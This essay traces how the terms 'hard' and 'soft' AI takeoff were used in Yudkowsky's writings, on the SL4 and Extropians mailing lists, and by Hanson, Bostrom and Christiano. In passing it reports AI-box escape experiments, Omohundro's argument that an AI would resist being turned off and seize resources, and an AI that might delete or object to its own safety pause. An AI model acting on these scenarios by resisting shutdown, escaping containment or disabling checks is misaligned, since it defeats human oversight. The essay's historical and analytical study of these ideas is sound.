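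Yudkowsky named two kinds of takeoff that the counter would miss. In one, the improvements get much better without becoming more numerous. In the other, the program reaches general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The program might also mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. He expected almost all the alarms to be false, but still thought every self-improving system should have a counter, since it would give most of the benefit for little effort.

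A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might object. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to accept the pause as one of its own goals, on the grounds that growing too far without guidance could make it less friendly. He thought the pause could still only be temporary, because no sensible system of goals could justify a permanent one, and the option to pause would disappear once the AI could predict anything its programmers might tell it.

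### What LOGI says about speed

LOGI's section on seed AI argues that an AI would not stay near human level for long, though it doesn't use the word "takeoff". Yudkowsky saw no sign that human intelligence is an upper limit, since humans are just the first species clever enough to ask whether it is. He argued that because AI has different hardware and designers, it would be a great coincidence if its progress stalled at exactly the human level. He concluded that an AI could remain well below or well above that level, but not at it.

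This is a strong argument against a long pause at human level, but it doesn't show that an AI would pass through that level quickly. An AI that improved slightly every year wouldn't pause there either, but it might take decades to get through. For the passage to take only days or hours, the rounds of self-improvement would have to be very short as well as self-sustaining.

The sharp snap that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998 would not necessarily be quick. He expected slow progress only where people intervened or added computing power, but allowed that the AI might run slowly enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion".

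In LOGI, Yudkowsky wrote that we have "no idea" where the point of open-ended self-improvement lies or how fast progress will be after it. He meant this as a warning that the point could come early and that progress could then be fast, so he wasn't withdrawing his 2001 forecast. But unlike in 2001, he gave no duration and didn't say that an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

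## How mailing lists used the terms and how the meaning later changed

Most of the early argument about Yudkowsky's forecast took place on two email lists, Extropians and SL4. Yudkowsky founded SL4 to discuss the Singularity. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how radical a future someone can contemplate calmly. The list was running by October 1, 2000, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sent it a message, which Brian Atkins forwarded to the Extropians list the next day. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, Christian Szegedy, then at the University of Bonn, and Justin Corwin also wrote on SL4. Corwin reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

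### What list members meant by "hard"

In August 2001, two months after *Creating Friendly AI* put the length of a hard takeoff at "days or hours", Yudkowsky defined the term on SL4 without any duration. He wrote that it means the AI has begun a course of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. By this definition, a takeoff that lasted thirty years would be hard if the AI worked alone, and one that lasted three days would not be if the AI needed constant help from its programmers. The two definitions are different, but he probably thought they picked out the same event, because he expected an AI to improve very fast once it no longer needed people.

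He also warned that an AI could start modifying its own code without setting off a hard takeoff. He expected an AI to modify itself blindly at first, then with some understanding of its own design, and only later to bring its design skills up to human level. His best guess was that the takeoff would begin after the AI could think in a roughly human style but well before it was a human's equal, though he couldn't rule out an earlier start. He thought he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which were necessary, so he couldn't point to a missing part and promise that no hard takeoff would happen until someone built it.

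Other people on the lists mostly used "hard" to mean fast. That December, an Extropian named Spike Jones had been thinking about a remark of Yudkowsky's about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model". In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) asked for alternatives, with equations if possible. He suspected that the true growth equation might contain a term nobody knew about because it had always been zero at historical speeds. His example was a misguided AI that tries to halt or reverse the growth of AI. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real thing. But his idea requires several capable AIs at once, and enough time for one to obstruct another. This might slow a takeoff that was already gradual, but it would do little to slow one that is over in hours.

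In April 2002 Jones described the "hardest takeoff" he knew of, in which an AI writes all the necessary software without human guidance in the last few minutes before the Singularity, then uploads everyone into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He attributed this roughly to "Eliezer et al" and asked whether he had it right. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with the right goals would not upload people against their will, but he didn't comment on the timescale. The few minutes are therefore Jones's impression of what hard-takeoff believers thought, and Yudkowsky's silence is weak evidence that he agreed.

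### What might slow self-improvement

Hardware was one candidate. In May 2001 Hal Finney pointed out that an AI might need the internet's computing power to become superhuman, yet might already have to be superhuman, at least as a programmer, to redesign itself for a network so slow and scattered. Yudkowsky agreed that in that case there would be no Singularity until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely, because he expected software to be the main constraint. If progress was smooth, he expected an AI to be able to take off using the internet a month or two before it could on the fastest supercomputer, and to be able to take off on whatever machine its makers had used to develop it after another month or two. He still thought the delay mattered, since ten million people could easily die in a few months at the current death rate.

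This estimate assumes very fast progress before the takeoff begins. Suppose the internet offered a thousand times the computing power of the developers' own machine, and better software could replace hardware one for one. To close the gap, the software would have to become a thousand times more efficient, which is about ten doublings. Doing that in two to four months would require a doubling every six to twelve days. At one doubling a year, it would take about ten years. Even if Yudkowsky was right that software was the harder problem, it doesn't follow that having less hardware would cause a delay of only a few months.

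The next day Samantha Atkins complained that the "fast path" relied on "friggin magic", since it assumed that people could build a superintelligence and also make it wise and friendly. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness had nothing to do with it. On the fast path, an AI above some threshold reaches superintelligence fairly quickly. He described the slow path as AI reaching human level and then staying there for fifty years, which he called "screamingly anthropomorphic". This objection, like his later argument in LOGI, applies to a long halt at human level but not to an AI that keeps improving over years or decades.

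Atkins raised a different doubt in November 2010, in a thread called *Hard Takeoff* on the Extropians' later list. She wrote that people can improve themselves in many ways, but few take the trouble. An AI that was not autonomous would do what its owners told it to, and they might not make drastic improvement a high priority. Michael Anissimov answered with a passage by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Omohundro's argument is about machines that pursue their own goals, so it doesn't answer Atkins's point about machines that don't. Her argument about the owners is weaker, because a company competing with other AI companies would have an obvious reason to order the improvements.

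In May 2002, Robert Bradbury found a hard takeoff questionable, "at least in the physical realm", because he expected humanity to adapt gradually over about a thousand years. Leitl granted that moving matter takes time and that some technologies might need the whole energy output of a star. But he thought exponential growth would still look very quick by present standards, and that machines built from asteroids and moons would not need many years to dim the Sun. Both men could be right if the intelligence arrives in days and the construction takes years, and most definitions of a hard takeoff cover only the intelligence.

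Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about human help. In June 2002, in an SL4 thread that had started as "How hard a Singularity?", Goertzel argued that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could rewrite its own code drastically enough to become much smarter. He thought people would teach it ways of thinking by solving problems with it. Mathematicians, for instance, learn which proof strategies tend to work, mostly by reading other people's proofs, because textbooks rarely spell this out. Programmers learn in much the same way from other people's code.

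Yudkowsky expected the opposite order. He wrote that an AI "lives right next to source code", while human language is much further away. He argued that it can experiment on code quickly, without knowing about the outside world, and find its own solutions. Goertzel answered that code requires far more complicated reasoning than ordinary language, which is why most people can't program. He said that English sentences rarely nest one "every" inside another, but programs are full of similar constructions.

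They agreed that an AI that masters its own code early will have less left to learn when it reaches human level, and so will go from human to vastly superhuman intelligence faster, while one that learns mainly from people may reach human level with the hardest skill still to learn. Large language models later learned language and programming together, largely from things people had written, which is closer to Goertzel's picture. They won't necessarily learn slowly from then on, because an AI that has learned to program from people can still experiment on code by itself.

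Nobody on the lists could say what the growth curve should look like. In February 2002 Yudkowsky warned SL4 against extrapolating from human evolution and culture, because he classed both as only weakly self-improving. He suggested that a strongly self-improving AI might grow slower than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later. This prediction was more careful than his remarks about the fast path, and it allows for a long period of slow growth before any sudden acceleration.

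Yudkowsky was less patient with Kurzweil, whose forecasts followed steady exponential curves. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that their speed was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. He had also predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but a Singularity that would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Yudkowsky called both statements bizarre and concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress. But Kurzweil's reply makes sense if Hanson was right that chips get harder to design, because progress would then need faster minds just to keep its old pace.

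### Whether a soft takeoff would be safer

In October 2000, according to Yudkowsky, Goertzel was imagining a friendly AI that grew slowly beyond human intelligence and still operated within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one.

By May 2003 Goertzel's view had partly changed. He wrote on SL4 that people who expected a hard takeoff were counting on a radical insight into AI design, followed by a favourable run of self-improvement in one system. In a soft takeoff, he wrote, people would approach true AI gradually, which would leave room for regulation and careful peer review. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

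Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, was more confident that there would be time. He expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, when intelligence would increase very quickly. He thought technical problems would remain after the first signs of intelligence, and that a machine would need a great deal of experience to learn good judgement. People need decades for this, and higher animals generally mature more slowly than lower ones. A superintelligent machine might learn faster but also have more to learn.

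He wanted governments to use those years to regulate AI, and thought the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was close to 1. He said most SL4 members preferred no regulation. He answered the objection that rules would only hold back responsible projects by arguing that outlaw projects would have trouble hiding their computers and staff, while a government project might have a budget comparable to that of national defence. He conceded that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came before the public and the government could react.

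Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds of a safe Singularity, and said the challenge had so far defeated every advocate of regulation. Hibbard began his reply by saying that his argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, which may be a good reason to look for a rule but doesn't supply one. The exchange exposed a gap in the case for soft takeoff, because people who have more time still need to work out what to do with it. This gap doesn't make a hard takeoff any safer, since people would know just as little and have no time to learn.

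### From speed to locality and smoothness

In late 2008 Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated the question on a blog. Hanson opened with "UberTool", an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so well that it could take over much of the world economy. He doubted that any one firm or AI project could do this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades or longer. But he did not rule out very rapid growth, since he also wrote "Emulations Go Foom", a post about copies of human brains running on computers. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether the growth would be local, meaning that one project would leave everyone else behind.

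Vinge didn't require a hard takeoff to be local. His favourite scenario in 1998 was a very hard takeoff spread across an enormous number of machines. The LessWrong Wiki later included a local rise in its description of a hard takeoff, which Vinge's scenario doesn't easily fit.

In his post *Hard Takeoff* (December 2, 2008), Yudkowsky predicted a discontinuity at the point where an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He thought a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength. His own doubling model supports his claim about the shape of the curve, but a runaway in that model can still take a long time. If each doubling takes 1.9 times the work of the one before, and the first lasts two years, the whole series lasts 40 years. Some readers complained that the post gave no firm duration. Another thought Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that most of an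 AI's ability would be "written in the code". If most of it lies in what the AI has learned, rewriting the code improves the AI less.

Later writers who did give durations stretched "hard" a good deal. Goertzel, writing with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, allowed "months or less", and the wiki's limit is also months. The current LessWrong Wiki gives a soft takeoff years or decades, perhaps because the learning algorithm demands too much hardware or because the AI must wait for feedback from the real world. It also says that takeoff ends when the AI can control the fate of civilisation, a test of power as well as intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a middle category in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter on speed, gives his three ranges as minutes to days (fast), months or years (moderate) and decades or centuries (slow). The same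 transition can therefore have quite different names:

| Length of transition | Vinge (2005) | LessWrong Wiki | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | hard, if it comes without warning | hard | fast |
| 3 months | neither | hard | moderate |
| 3 years | soft | soft | moderate |
| 30 years | soft | soft | slow |

Bostrom also wrote the old disagreement as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

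Optimization power is the effort, weighted by skill, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does most of the work, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as Hanson might expect, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. The equation leaves open how recalcitrance will change as intelligence grows, which is the point in dispute.

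The AI researcher Paul Christiano took "slow" further from its ordinary meaning in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. This counts as "slow" because the curve rises without a sudden jump. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on September 14, 2021, and the introduction to their discussion, *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, described "soft" in the same way. In a soft takeoff, investment and capabilities ramp up continuously, and the world already looks strange by the time general AI arrives. The introduction described "hard" as a phase change and did not give a number of hours or years for either term.

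This usage has confused people, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out. If AI improves smoothly, early systems can help with AI research, so superintelligence may arrive sooner than it would through a sudden jump without such help. A policymaker who hears "slow" may reasonably conclude that there is plenty of time. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and lists "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives, though those two terms already implied particular durations.
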